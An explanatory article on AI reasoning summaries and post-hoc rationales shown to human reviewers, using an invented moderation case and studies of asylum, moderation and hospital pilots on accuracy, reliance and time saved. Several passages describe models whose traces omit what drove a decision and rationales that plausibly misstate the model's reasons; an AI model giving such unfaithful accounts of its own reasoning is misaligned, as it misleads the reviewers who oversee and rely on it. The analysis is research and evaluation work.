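# AI-written reasoning summaries for human decision-makers: speed, accuracy and faithfulness

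## What is a reasoning summary, and how does it reach the person deciding?

A reasoning summary is a short account of the text an AI model generated while working towards an answer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now often write out long intermediate working before they answer, and a second model may shorten it to a few sentences for a human reader. Organisations that decide many cases a day have a use for these summaries, because a content moderator, asylum caseworker or doctor who receives a machine's recommendation will usually want reasons for it but have little time to read them.

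Take a moderator at a social media company. Her screen shows a post from a neighbourhood group that three users have reported: "We all know which house on Mill Lane the rat lives in. Somebody should pay him a visit tonight." The company's rules forbid posts that threaten a person whom readers can identify, or that urge others to threaten him. Under the post stands a recommendation to remove it, followed by four sentences:

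> The post singles out a man by the street he lives on. An earlier comment in the thread gives his house number. The call to "pay him a visit tonight" reads as an invitation to intimidate him. The post therefore breaks the rule on threats against identifiable people.

She can remove the post, leave it up, or pass it to a senior colleague.

The case is invented, but software like this exists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a company's written policy and a piece of user content, generates its reasoning, and then outputs a decision under the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, explains how to feed that reasoning into moderation teams' systems.

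### Four texts about one post

The moderator cannot tell from the four sentences how they were produced. A model may have summarized the reasoning behind the recommendation, or the company's software may have asked a model to justify removal after the recommendation was made. People call both an "explanation", which obscures a large difference between them.

The working itself is the *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates step by step before its final answer. Many researchers and companies call it the chain of thought. For the Mill Lane post it might run like this:

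> "Pay him a visit" could be a threat, or it could mean neighbours going round to complain. "Rat" may mean informer, because someone in the thread says he talked to the police. Comment 14 is just "12", which might be his house number. If so, people can find him. The author had a post removed in March. There is no explicit violence. This is borderline, but I would remove it.

Real traces can be far longer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

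A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace. If the moderator sees only this summary, she doesn't see the innocent reading of the post, the author's earlier removal or the word "borderline". It is debatable whether she should know about the earlier removal, but she would surely have wanted to see "borderline", since it bears on whether to escalate the case.

A *post-hoc rationale* is an explanation that a model writes after the answer, to justify it. The software gives the model the post, the rule and the verdict, and prompts it for reasons. The model might write, "Removal is appropriate because the post urges a group to confront a named individual at his home, which creates a serious risk of violence." The post names nobody, but the rationale can sound convincing despite this error. A rationale may match the way the model reached its verdict, but nothing ensures that it does.

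The reasons may come from a different model than the recommendation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared how people judge AI answers when they see different kinds of explanation. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the rationales in support of R1's answers.

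A *case summary* condenses the case file and makes no recommendation. Here it might read: "Posted at 21:40 in a group of 2,300 members. Three reports, all for threats. The thread concerns a resident who spoke to the police about thefts. Comment 14 consists of the number 12. The author has one earlier removal." An asylum caseworker might get a similar summary instead of a long interview transcript. A case summary describes the case and makes no claim about any model's reasons, so the test is whether it matches the file. It can still steer the reader by leaving things out.

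### From the computation to the reader

When the moderation software sends the post and the rule to a model, the model turns the text into numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call this a forward pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single forward pass is poorly suited to problems that need an open-ended number of steps, because it uses the same number of layers for an easy input as for a hard one. Within one pass, the model cannot choose its next step based on an intermediate result and stop when it is done.

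A model can get round the limit by writing out its steps, because each token it generates becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result for an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. If it may generate *t(n)* tokens on an input of length *n*, it can simulate any *t(n)*-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. This is a good reason to take traces seriously, since the written steps can be part of the computation on a hard problem.

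A reasoning trace may not include everything that influenced the model's decision, because much of the computation happens inside each forward pass and never becomes text. Three users' reports of the Mill Lane post might push the model towards removing it, even if the trace never mentions the reports. Experimenters have found models leaving out influences like this. The trace can also include considerations that had no effect on the decision.

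Sometimes there is no trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, a model in the "adaptive" setting can skip the written reasoning when a request is simple. If the moderator's screen still shows four sentences of reasons for such a case, some model must have written them as part of the answer or after it.

Next, a second model may shorten the trace. Anthropic states that this is a different model from the one the developer called, and that the first model never receives the summary, so it cannot flag errors in it. Anthropic also states that summarisation preserves the key ideas, and researchers have begun to measure the gap between summaries and traces. A four-sentence summary is about a hundred tokens, so a trace of ten thousand tokens must shrink a hundredfold.

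OpenAI's summariser can lose material through filtering as well as compression. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a model that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content from display. This is harmless for most users, but a trace about a threatening post will naturally quote the threat, and the filter could remove the phrase the moderator most needs to see.

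A summariser can also add things that were not in the trace. OpenAI gives a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?". The summary, written in the first person, mentions the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm to the reply, but the reply is one plain sentence giving Paris as the capital. A developer can't check whether the idea of charm came from the trace or the summariser, because the trace does not come with the summary. The summariser may also have added the first-person voice, which makes the text read like someone recalling their own thinking.

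The summary then passes through the interface, where it can be lost altogether. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers complained that they had asked for summaries and received none. A reply said this was known and expected for the older models o3 and o3-pro under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide to the Gemini models' reasoning, warns developers to allow for reasoning blocks with an empty or missing summary, since some content, such as images, may have none. The designers of the moderation tool might then show only the first two sentences of a summary, or put the heading "Why the AI recommended this" above a post-hoc rationale. That heading would present the rationale as the source of the recommendation, which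 the text can't show.

Finally, the moderator reads the summary, probably quickly and perhaps after two hundred other posts. Readers skip parts of a text and assume things it doesn't say. Palod and colleagues point out that people often treat a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, although research gives reason to doubt this. The moderator may well make the same assumption about a summary, which is one step further from the model's computation.

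### What the providers show, and the reasons they give

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest providers of these models, withhold the full reasoning traces of their hosted models and offer summaries instead. OpenAI returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. Anthropic has no setting that returns the full trace, and its newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer turns the summary on. Google also provides summaries from its Gemini models through a setting. All three providers still charge customers for the full trace.

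The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

OpenAI has given several reasons for not showing users a model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says the chain of thought may include "unaligned content", such as reasoning about answers that would break OpenAI's policies, and also cites "competitive reasons". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites only safety. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models, can see the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI tells developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions to the model.

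Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for withholding the full reasoning. Its *Preserved thinking* describes one kind of misuse, distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on an advanced model's outputs without permission. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to make this harder, and on several recent models it may also refuse requests to put the internal reasoning in the ordinary reply. Google explains what its summaries are for but gives no reason for withholding the rest. It recommends using them to work out why a model gave an unexpected response. Its reason, a strong claim for a summary, is that a developer can see how the model "arrived at its conclusion".

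These reasons may be good, but they concern harmful text, trade secrets and copying, and have little to do with whether a summary is sound enough to decide a case on. Some of them also don't fit the moderator well, because she reads harmful material for a living and the developer's instructions that OpenAI wants to keep from end users would include the policy she has to apply.

If the company she works for rents a hosted model, it can store the summary and, with some services, an encrypted copy of the trace that only the provider can open. When the author of the Mill Lane post appeals, nobody at the company can check the four sentences against the trace. If the company runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines, it can keep the trace and check the summary against it. It is less clear whether the company should also show traces to its moderators, because OpenAI's warning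 is about end users of a chat product, and trained employees are arguably different.

### Correct, faithful, plausible, useful

People who praise or criticise an AI explanation are often judging different things. The model's answer can be *correct* or incorrect. The explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what drove the model's output, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful or even true. It is *useful* if it helps the reader decide faster, make fewer mistakes or pass the right cases to a colleague. Any one of these four can fail while the other three hold.

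Suppose first that the model is wrong to recommend removing the post. The thread is about a birthday, "the Rat" is a quiz-team captain's nickname, and the visit is a surprise party. The model recommended removal because it took "rat" as an insult and "visit" as a threat. Its explanation sounds reasonable and accurately gives this reason, so the moderator knows which two words to check. She opens the thread, sees from the balloons that it is about a party, and leaves the post up.

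The threat could also be real and the explanation unfaithful. The summary's four sentences cite the street, the house number and the call for a visit, which are all good grounds for removal, and the moderator confirms them in seconds. But the model recommended removal because of the three user reports, and would have recommended leaving the post up without them. The moderator decides this case correctly but doesn't discover this weakness, which will cause harm the next time a threat goes unreported. The model's correct recommendation doesn't alert her to it either. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can reach right answers through memorised examples or shortcuts, so a right answer is weak evidence of a sound process.

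An explanation can also fail only on plausibility. Suppose it reads, "Remove, mainly because of comment 14, which consists of the number 12." This accurately reports what drove the model but looks like nonsense. The moderator opens the thread to see what went wrong, realises that 12 is the house number, and removes the post with more confidence than a smoother explanation would have given her.

An explanation can also be faithful and convincing without being useful. The model rightly recommends removing the post because its writer urges people to go to a man's home at night, and the explanation gives exactly that reason. The moderator already noticed this when she read the post, so the explanation takes her ten seconds to read and changes nothing. Longer texts can do more harm than wasting time. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*,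 distinguish the trace from the form in which a reader sees it, and note that people can struggle to find the error in a trace even when it is accurate or faithful.

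## How can we tell whether a summary helps its reader?

The Mill Lane moderator's employer can only learn whether summaries help by comparing many decisions moderators make with summaries against many they make without them. One correct decision isn't enough, since she might have removed the post anyway. The employer also has to know which of the model's recommendations were right, and companies often don't know this for everyday cases.

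### Counting right and wrong decisions

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every case has two possible verdicts and that nobody can escalate. A reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation then decides the case correctly. Each decision falls into one of four groups:

- *A*: the model is right and the reviewer accepts its answer.
- *B*: the model is right and the reviewer rejects its answer.
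- *C*: the model is wrong and the reviewer accepts its answer.
- *D*: the model is wrong and the reviewer rejects its answer.

In an invented set of 1,000 cases (*N*), the model gets 900 right. Summaries raise the share of its right answers that reviewers accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of its wrong answers that they accept from 50% to 65%. The table gives the usual measures for this model and for one that is right half the time, assuming reviewers accept both models' right and wrong answers at these rates.

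| Measure | Formula | 90% model, no summary | 90% model, summary | 50% model, no summary | 50% model, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | (*A* + *D*) / *N* | 77% | 84.5% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Reliance | (*A* + *C*) / *N* | 77% | 87.5% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Acceptance rate for correct answers | *A* / (*A* + *B*) | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrongful acceptance rate | *C* / (*C* + *D*) | 50% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
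| False trust | *C* / (*A* + *C*) | 6.5% | 7.4% | 38.5% | 41.9% |

Decision time is the time from opening a case to recording a verdict, averaged over all cases. It means little by itself, since a reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would be the fastest.

With the better model, summaries raise accuracy from 77% to 84.5%, but reviewers also accept more wrong answers, 65 instead of 50. Accuracy still rises because they reject 90 fewer right answers, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't show the 15 extra errors. With the worse model, the same summaries lower accuracy from 65% to 62.5%.

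If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and summaries raise the acceptance rate by *g* for correct answers and by *h* for wrong answers, then accuracy changes by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*. Here *g* is 0.10 and *h* is 0.15, so summaries raise accuracy only if the model is right more than 60% of the time. Two research teams could test the same summaries on equally skilled reviewers and report opposite findings because one used a more accurate model.

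Even the gain with the better model comes from reviewers accepting more answers, not from better judgement. If they accepted 77% of its answers at random, they would decide 71.6% of cases correctly. If they accepted 87.5% at random, they would get 80% right. The greater willingness to accept therefore adds 8.4 points, while the reviewers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones contributes slightly less than before (4.5 points instead of 5.4). Telling reviewers that the model is usually right might have helped as much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation more formally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people's results with the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and split the shortfall into a part due to relying too much or too little and a part due to failing to tell cases apart.

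How often people follow an AI is weak evidence of whether its summaries help them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy could range from one third, if they overrule the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they overrule it only when it is wrong.

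False trust also needs careful interpretation because it depends heavily on the model. The same wrongful acceptance rate of 65% corresponds to false trust of 7.4% in one half of the table and 41.9% in the other. Palod and colleagues point out that a reviewer can also keep false trust near zero by accepting almost nothing.

A more demanding test is whether the person and the model together beat the better of the two alone:

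Gain = accuracy together − max(accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the model alone)

Suppose reviewers get 75.5% of decisions right without a recommendation and 84.5% with recommendations and summaries, while the model alone gets 90%. With that help, reviewers are 9 points more accurate than they are alone, but 5.5 points less accurate than the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers compare the joint result only with the person alone, and by that standard these summaries pass easily.

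### When some errors cost more

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but few employers would consider all errors equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 cases are reported posts that the model recommends leaving up, and 100 of them are real threats. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation leaves a threat online, while one who rejects a correct recommendation removes a harmless post, whose author can appeal. The next table counts each harmless post removed as one unit of harm, and each threat left up as one, four or ten units.

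| Who decides | Harmless posts removed | Threats left up | Equal costs | Threat costs 4 | Threat costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer alone | 200 | 45 | 245 | 380 | 650 |
| Reviewer with recommendation | 180 | 50 | 230 | 380 | 680 |
| Reviewer with recommendation and summary | 90 | 65 | 155 | 350 | 740 |

If all errors are equally bad, the company should let the model decide. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, reviewers with summaries do best. If it is ten times as bad, the company should switch off both the summaries and the recommendations. Once a missed threat is more than six times as bad, summaries are no better than the recommendation alone, which the accuracy figures don't show.

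Some researchers build a fixed weighting into their score. Palod and colleagues report *F*0.5, which combines precision *P* (one minus false trust) with recall *R* (the acceptance rate for correct answers):

*F*0.5 = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

This measure gives more weight to avoiding wrongful acceptance. In the example with the 90% model, though, summaries still raise it from 0.905 to 0.920, which would mislead a company with the ten-to-one costs. Stating the costs openly is better. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of an explanation by the expected utility of the decisions people make after reading it. That definition allows any set of costs, although the paper's experiment counts all errors equally.

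### Why not just ask the reviewers?

It would be much easier to ask staff whether they trust the summaries and find them helpful. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether such ratings predict performance. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right on three quarters of them. It explained half its recommendations with photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

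People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the lists. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both. When the AI was wrong, however, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking the lists took more effort, so people skipped it and went along with the AI.

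That experiment is old for this field and used no language model, but Lim and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with reasoning written by GPT-5. Of their 50 participants, 13 chose as their favorite a format in which the model sets out a plan and then carries it out, and 11 chose plain step-by-step text. Participants located a planted error 57.1% of the time with the first format and 95.5% with the second. The two-vote difference is too small to show a clear preference, and other ratings matched performance better. Participants rated the plain text highest for how far they would rely on it and how easy it was to understand. Some rating questions may track performance well, but researchers have to measure performance to know which ones.

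A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer because of a summary doesn't know the answer is wrong, so she will probably rate the summary as helpful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said a reasoning trace had helped them understand the model then judged its answer correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who said it hadn't. Ratings are still worth collecting because staff may ignore a tool they dislike, but ratings can't replace a count of correct decisions. Shu and colleagues have trained explanations on people's decisions instead of their preferences.

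### Who should see what

A test of summaries needs one group of reviewers who see only the AI's recommendation and another who see the recommendation with its summary. Without the first group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the recommendation. A third group, working without AI, shows how reviewers perform on their own.

Buçinca and colleagues compared three groups. People without the AI got 46% right, people with only its recommendations got 68%, and people with both recommendations and explanations got 74%. The recommendations account for 22 points of the 28-point gain, but without the middle group, a reader might have credited all of it to the explanations. People would also have scored roughly 74% by accepting every recommendation. The first two groups had only 18 and 19 members, so the exact split is uncertain.

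The reviewers also have to do the real task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave people the correct answer and asked them to predict what the AI would decide, and 62% preferred the photographs. The preference was reversed when people had to make the decision themselves.

A further option is to ask each reviewer for a verdict before she sees the recommendation and again afterwards. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, explain why this matters: a person who already agreed with the AI gives no clear sign of relying on it. They look only at cases where the two first disagree, and use three measures:

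- Switch fraction = verdicts switched to match the AI / all first disagreements
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first verdicts that the person corrects after right advice / all wrong first verdicts that meet right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first verdicts that the person keeps despite wrong advice / all right first verdicts that meet wrong advice

The 65 wrong answers that reviewers with summaries accepted from the 90% model could include 45 where the reviewer had already made the same mistake unaided and 20 where the model changed a right verdict. Reviewers kept the other 35 right verdicts, so relative self-reliance would be 35/55, or 64%. If they also first disagreed with 200 of the model's right answers and then accepted 110 of them, relative AI reliance would be 110/200, or 55%, and the switch fraction would be 130/255, or 51%.

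Published figures for "overreliance" are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In this example, the wrongful acceptance rate is 65%. Reviewers who had the right verdict and then received wrong advice abandoned their verdict in 20 of 55 cases, or 36%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. That formula gives 20/255, or 8%, for the same behaviour.

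Researchers used some form of this step-by-step design in 20 of those 22 experiments. The design suits a laboratory better than a moderation queue, where moderators normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a post. Asking for a first verdict may also change the result, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people did best when they gave their own verdict first.

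### How many wrong answers does a study need?

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the wrongful acceptance rate from 54% to 47%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of wrong answers in each group should be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.54 and *p*₂ is 0.47. This comes to 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0049, or about 800.

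The formula treats every judgement as independent, but a credulous reviewer will tend to accept many wrong answers. If each person judges *m* wrong answers, and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, researchers should multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 260 people making 1,040 judgements if each person judges four wrong answers, or 98 people making 3,920 judgements if each person judges forty.

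The fall from 54% to 47% is roughly the difference Palod and colleagues found between people who saw only the model's answer and people who also saw arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four wrong answers, giving about 100 such judgements per group. Even if all the judgements were independent, a study of that size would detect a real seven-point fall only about one time in six. Their result is a reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence for a decision to buy software.

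A model that is right 90% of the time produces 800 wrong answers in 8,000 cases. Researchers usually can't pay for 8,000 judgements in each group, so they raise the share of errors. Palod and colleagues chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect model. Lim and colleagues planted a single error in each of 42 traces and checked it by hand, so they also knew where the error was. However, reviewers who keep catching mistakes will grow suspicious, and their wrongful acceptance rate may be lower than it would be with a model that seldom errs. The worked example leaves out this effect because it uses the same acceptance rates for both models. A company could instead add a few planted errors to a normal day's queue, provided it corrects the resulting decisions before they take effect.

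The participants in an experiment matter as much as the cases. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and that seven used a simulated AI. Such participants are cheap to recruit, and researchers can give them a stake in the result, as Palod and colleagues did by paying 25 cents for each correct judgement. But a participant who sees eight problems in twenty minutes has neither a moderator's experience nor the fatigue of reviewing a two hundredth post that day. Experience should make moderators harder to fool and fatigue probably does the opposite, so these experiments could overestimate or underestimate how often moderators would be fooled.

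## Do summaries save staff time?

A few teams have timed professionals instead of crowd workers. British asylum caseworkers, Snapchat moderators and doctors in a Stanford hospital unit all worked faster with written aids, saving between 1.3 seconds and 23 minutes a case, although the doctors' gain could be due to chance. The caseworkers and doctors had case summaries, and the moderators had rationales that the researchers took from human annotators, but none of them had a reasoning summary.

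### The asylum pilots

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides asylum claims based partly on interviews whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense a transcript into a short document and makes no recommendation on the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the tool, in May to June and September to October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first trial and 45 in the second, while 15 others in each trial worked without them. Caseworkers logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

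From October to December 2024 the department also tested Asylum Policy Search, a chat assistant that finds and summarises official guidance on claimants' home countries. Its users saved 37 minutes per case. Most of that saving probably came from faster searching, so it is weak evidence that summaries of the case itself save time.

The 23-minute figure is rough. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, doesn't mention assigning caseworkers at random, and gives no margin of error. In the search pilot, it checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it reports no such check for the summaries, so the caseworkers with summaries may have had easier files.

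A bigger problem is that technical specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, so the pilot measured the effect of summaries that had already been checked. The Home Office doesn't say whether it counted the specialists' time, and it left value for money to a larger study.

The time specialists spent checking summaries could easily outweigh the time saved. Of every 100 summaries the tool produced, 91 reached a caseworker. If each of those saved 23 minutes, the saving is about 21 minutes per summary produced. A specialist who took longer than that to check each summary would have used more time than the summaries saved. Caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript, and a specialist looking for missing information has to read the transcript too. She doesn't have to assess the claim, so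 she should be quicker, but to break even she would have to be more than three times as quick. The pilot may well have used more staff time than it saved. That is acceptable in a trial, where screening protects the claimants, but the 23 minutes isn't a net saving.

Even after the screening, about six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. While 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Some interviewees said they saved very little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

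### When does checking cancel the saving?

Before the tool's rollout, the campaign group behind Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* argued that the need to verify AI output often adds to people's work. Whether it does so here depends on how often caseworkers check and how long a check takes:

Time with a summary = *r* + *qc*

A caseworker takes time *r* to read the summary and then has a probability *q* of going to the source, where checking takes time *c*. If the job takes *T* without a summary, the summary saves her time on average only when *q* is below (*T* − *r*)/*c*.

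Suppose that *T* is 72 minutes (as in the pilot), that the summary takes five minutes to read, and that following references to the key passages takes 15 minutes. The next table compares a caseworker who checks the summary by reading the whole transcript with one who follows the references.

| Chance of checking | Reads whole transcript (72 min) | Follows references (15 min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | saves 67 min | saves 67 min |
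| 25% | saves 49 min | saves 63 min |
| 50% | saves 31 min | saves 60 min |
| 75% | saves 13 min | saves 56 min |
| 100% | loses 5 min | saves 52 min |

Without references, the saving disappears once she checks 93% of cases. With them, she could check every case and still save most of an hour, so leaving them out to simplify the pilot looks like a mistake. But a reference can only lead her to a passage that the summary mentions. If the tool left out the claimant's account of a second arrest, she will find it only by reading the transcript. Such omissions are common in medicine. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts.

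Under this model, two statements to Parliament by the Home Office minister Alex Norris are also in tension. In March 2026, Norris (2026) cited the 23-minute saving in *Asylum*, a written answer about the merits of AI in asylum work, without mentioning the screening. On 28 April, Norris wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they read every transcript at their normal speed, *q* is 100% and each summary adds five minutes to their work.

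Caseworkers could have reached the pilot's 49 minutes by reading the full transcript in 61% of cases and relying on the summary in the rest, which would break the rule, or by reading every transcript in 44 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, slightly overstates the case by arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Users told the Home Office that the summary served as a refresher, and a caseworker who already knows the basis of a claim can find her way through 50 pages faster. But she may also be skimming, which, unlike informed reading, puts the claimant at risk, and the logged times would be the same in either case.

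To look for harm, the Home Office had quality checkers review a sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar share in each, but the Home Office doesn't give the sample size. The checks themselves may also be unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that in the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers checked how specialists had assessed decisions, and only 38% of those checks came out satisfactory. That period is later than the pilot, but given this record, the Home Office can't put much weight on a sample that shows no difference.

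### The asylum tool in live use

On 20 April 2026, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The tool became operational a week later. Specialists now check only a small sample of its summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) estimates that they checked about 0.3% of those from April to July.

*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the British immigration-law news service EIN, reports that 22% of 203 summaries failed a first assessment. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. The campaigners call this significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two figures come from different tests. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a live summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting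 oriented in the case or give it a low score for consistency. They score omissions separately, and a summary can't fail for an omission alone, whereas specialists in the pilot removed summaries for missing information. The figures therefore don't show whether the tool has become worse, but caseworkers now receive summaries that the pilot would have kept from them.

This makes it doubtful that the 23-minute saving has carried over. Caseworkers who know that perhaps one summary in seven is faulty should check more, which takes time. If they don't know, they may keep the saving but make more mistakes, which also take time. Saving 23 minutes on each of 100 cases adds up to about 38 hours. One additional wrong decision would cancel that if the appeal and reconsideration took as much of officials' time.

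The Home Office's broader figures don't show whether summaries save time. EIN reports that the campaigners found caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. But Tuckett found that the number of cases awaiting a decision had fallen from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, and that caseworkers had been leaving at a rate of 42% a year. Either the smaller backlog or the staff turnover could reduce the number of decisions, whether or not caseworkers used summaries.

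Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, which was still in use in late October 2026. The group also commissioned a legal opinion, and EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the barristers' concern that no safeguard requires caseworkers to compare a summary with the original. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector is considering an investigation and that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. A useful evaluation would use software to measure how long caseworkers spend on each transcript when they work with summaries that nobody has screened.

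### Seconds per post

A summary can save a moderator far less reading. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat as each judged 2,400 posts. Of these, 800 had no rationale, 800 had a generic one (the policy rule that the post supposedly broke), and 800 had a structured one (tags on the offending words). For the post "immigrants are parasites", the generic rationale was a paragraph of policy about dehumanising speech. The structured one tagged "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

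Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. The generic explanations made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32). The structured ones saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with the same standard error, so the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds. That would let a moderator get through about 1,500 posts instead of 1,390 in seven hours of uninterrupted work. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

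Individual results varied widely around the average. With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all received the structured explanations in their first batch, when they were probably still getting used to posts unlike those they see at work. Afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored them. This is to be expected, since experienced moderators already know the policy.

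The researchers used explanations from a human-annotated dataset because the best model then available scored only 53% at producing them. They deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong and added another 10% of posts that broke no rule. Current models would probably score much higher, but the experiment measured the effect of good explanations, so a company would still have to test the quality of its own.

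The time model helps explain why the format mattered. The tags sat on words that the moderator had to read anyway, so they added almost nothing to *r*, and checking them meant looking at the same line. By contrast, the four sentences beside the Mill Lane post contain 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, or two thirds of the time these moderators spent on a whole post. They also mention a house number that appears elsewhere in the thread, so the moderator may open the thread to check it. If opening a thread takes 20 seconds, and summaries lead the moderator to open one more thread in every 15 posts, that alone uses up a saving of 1.34 seconds per post, though the extra checks may be worthwhile. In some experiments, persuasive explanations have also made people slower.

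### What doctors thought they saved

Stanford researchers checked doctors' estimates of the time they had saved against computer records. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever provides care next. The researchers built MedAgentBrief, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the summary's account of the hospital stay from the patient's notes. This draft is a case summary, but the doctors had to turn it into a finished document, so any time saved comes from writing as well as reading. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received new drafts by email every morning. They used the drafts for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

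Doctors in a pilot of AI discharge summaries believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but electronic records showed a saving of three minutes at best, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that nearly a third of the doctors estimated their saving at more than 15 minutes, and that the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes. That figure seems to be the maximum rather than the average, because of the seven doctors with earlier records for comparison, five became faster by up to 2.9 minutes and two became slower by up to 1.5. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the pilot had no comparison group.

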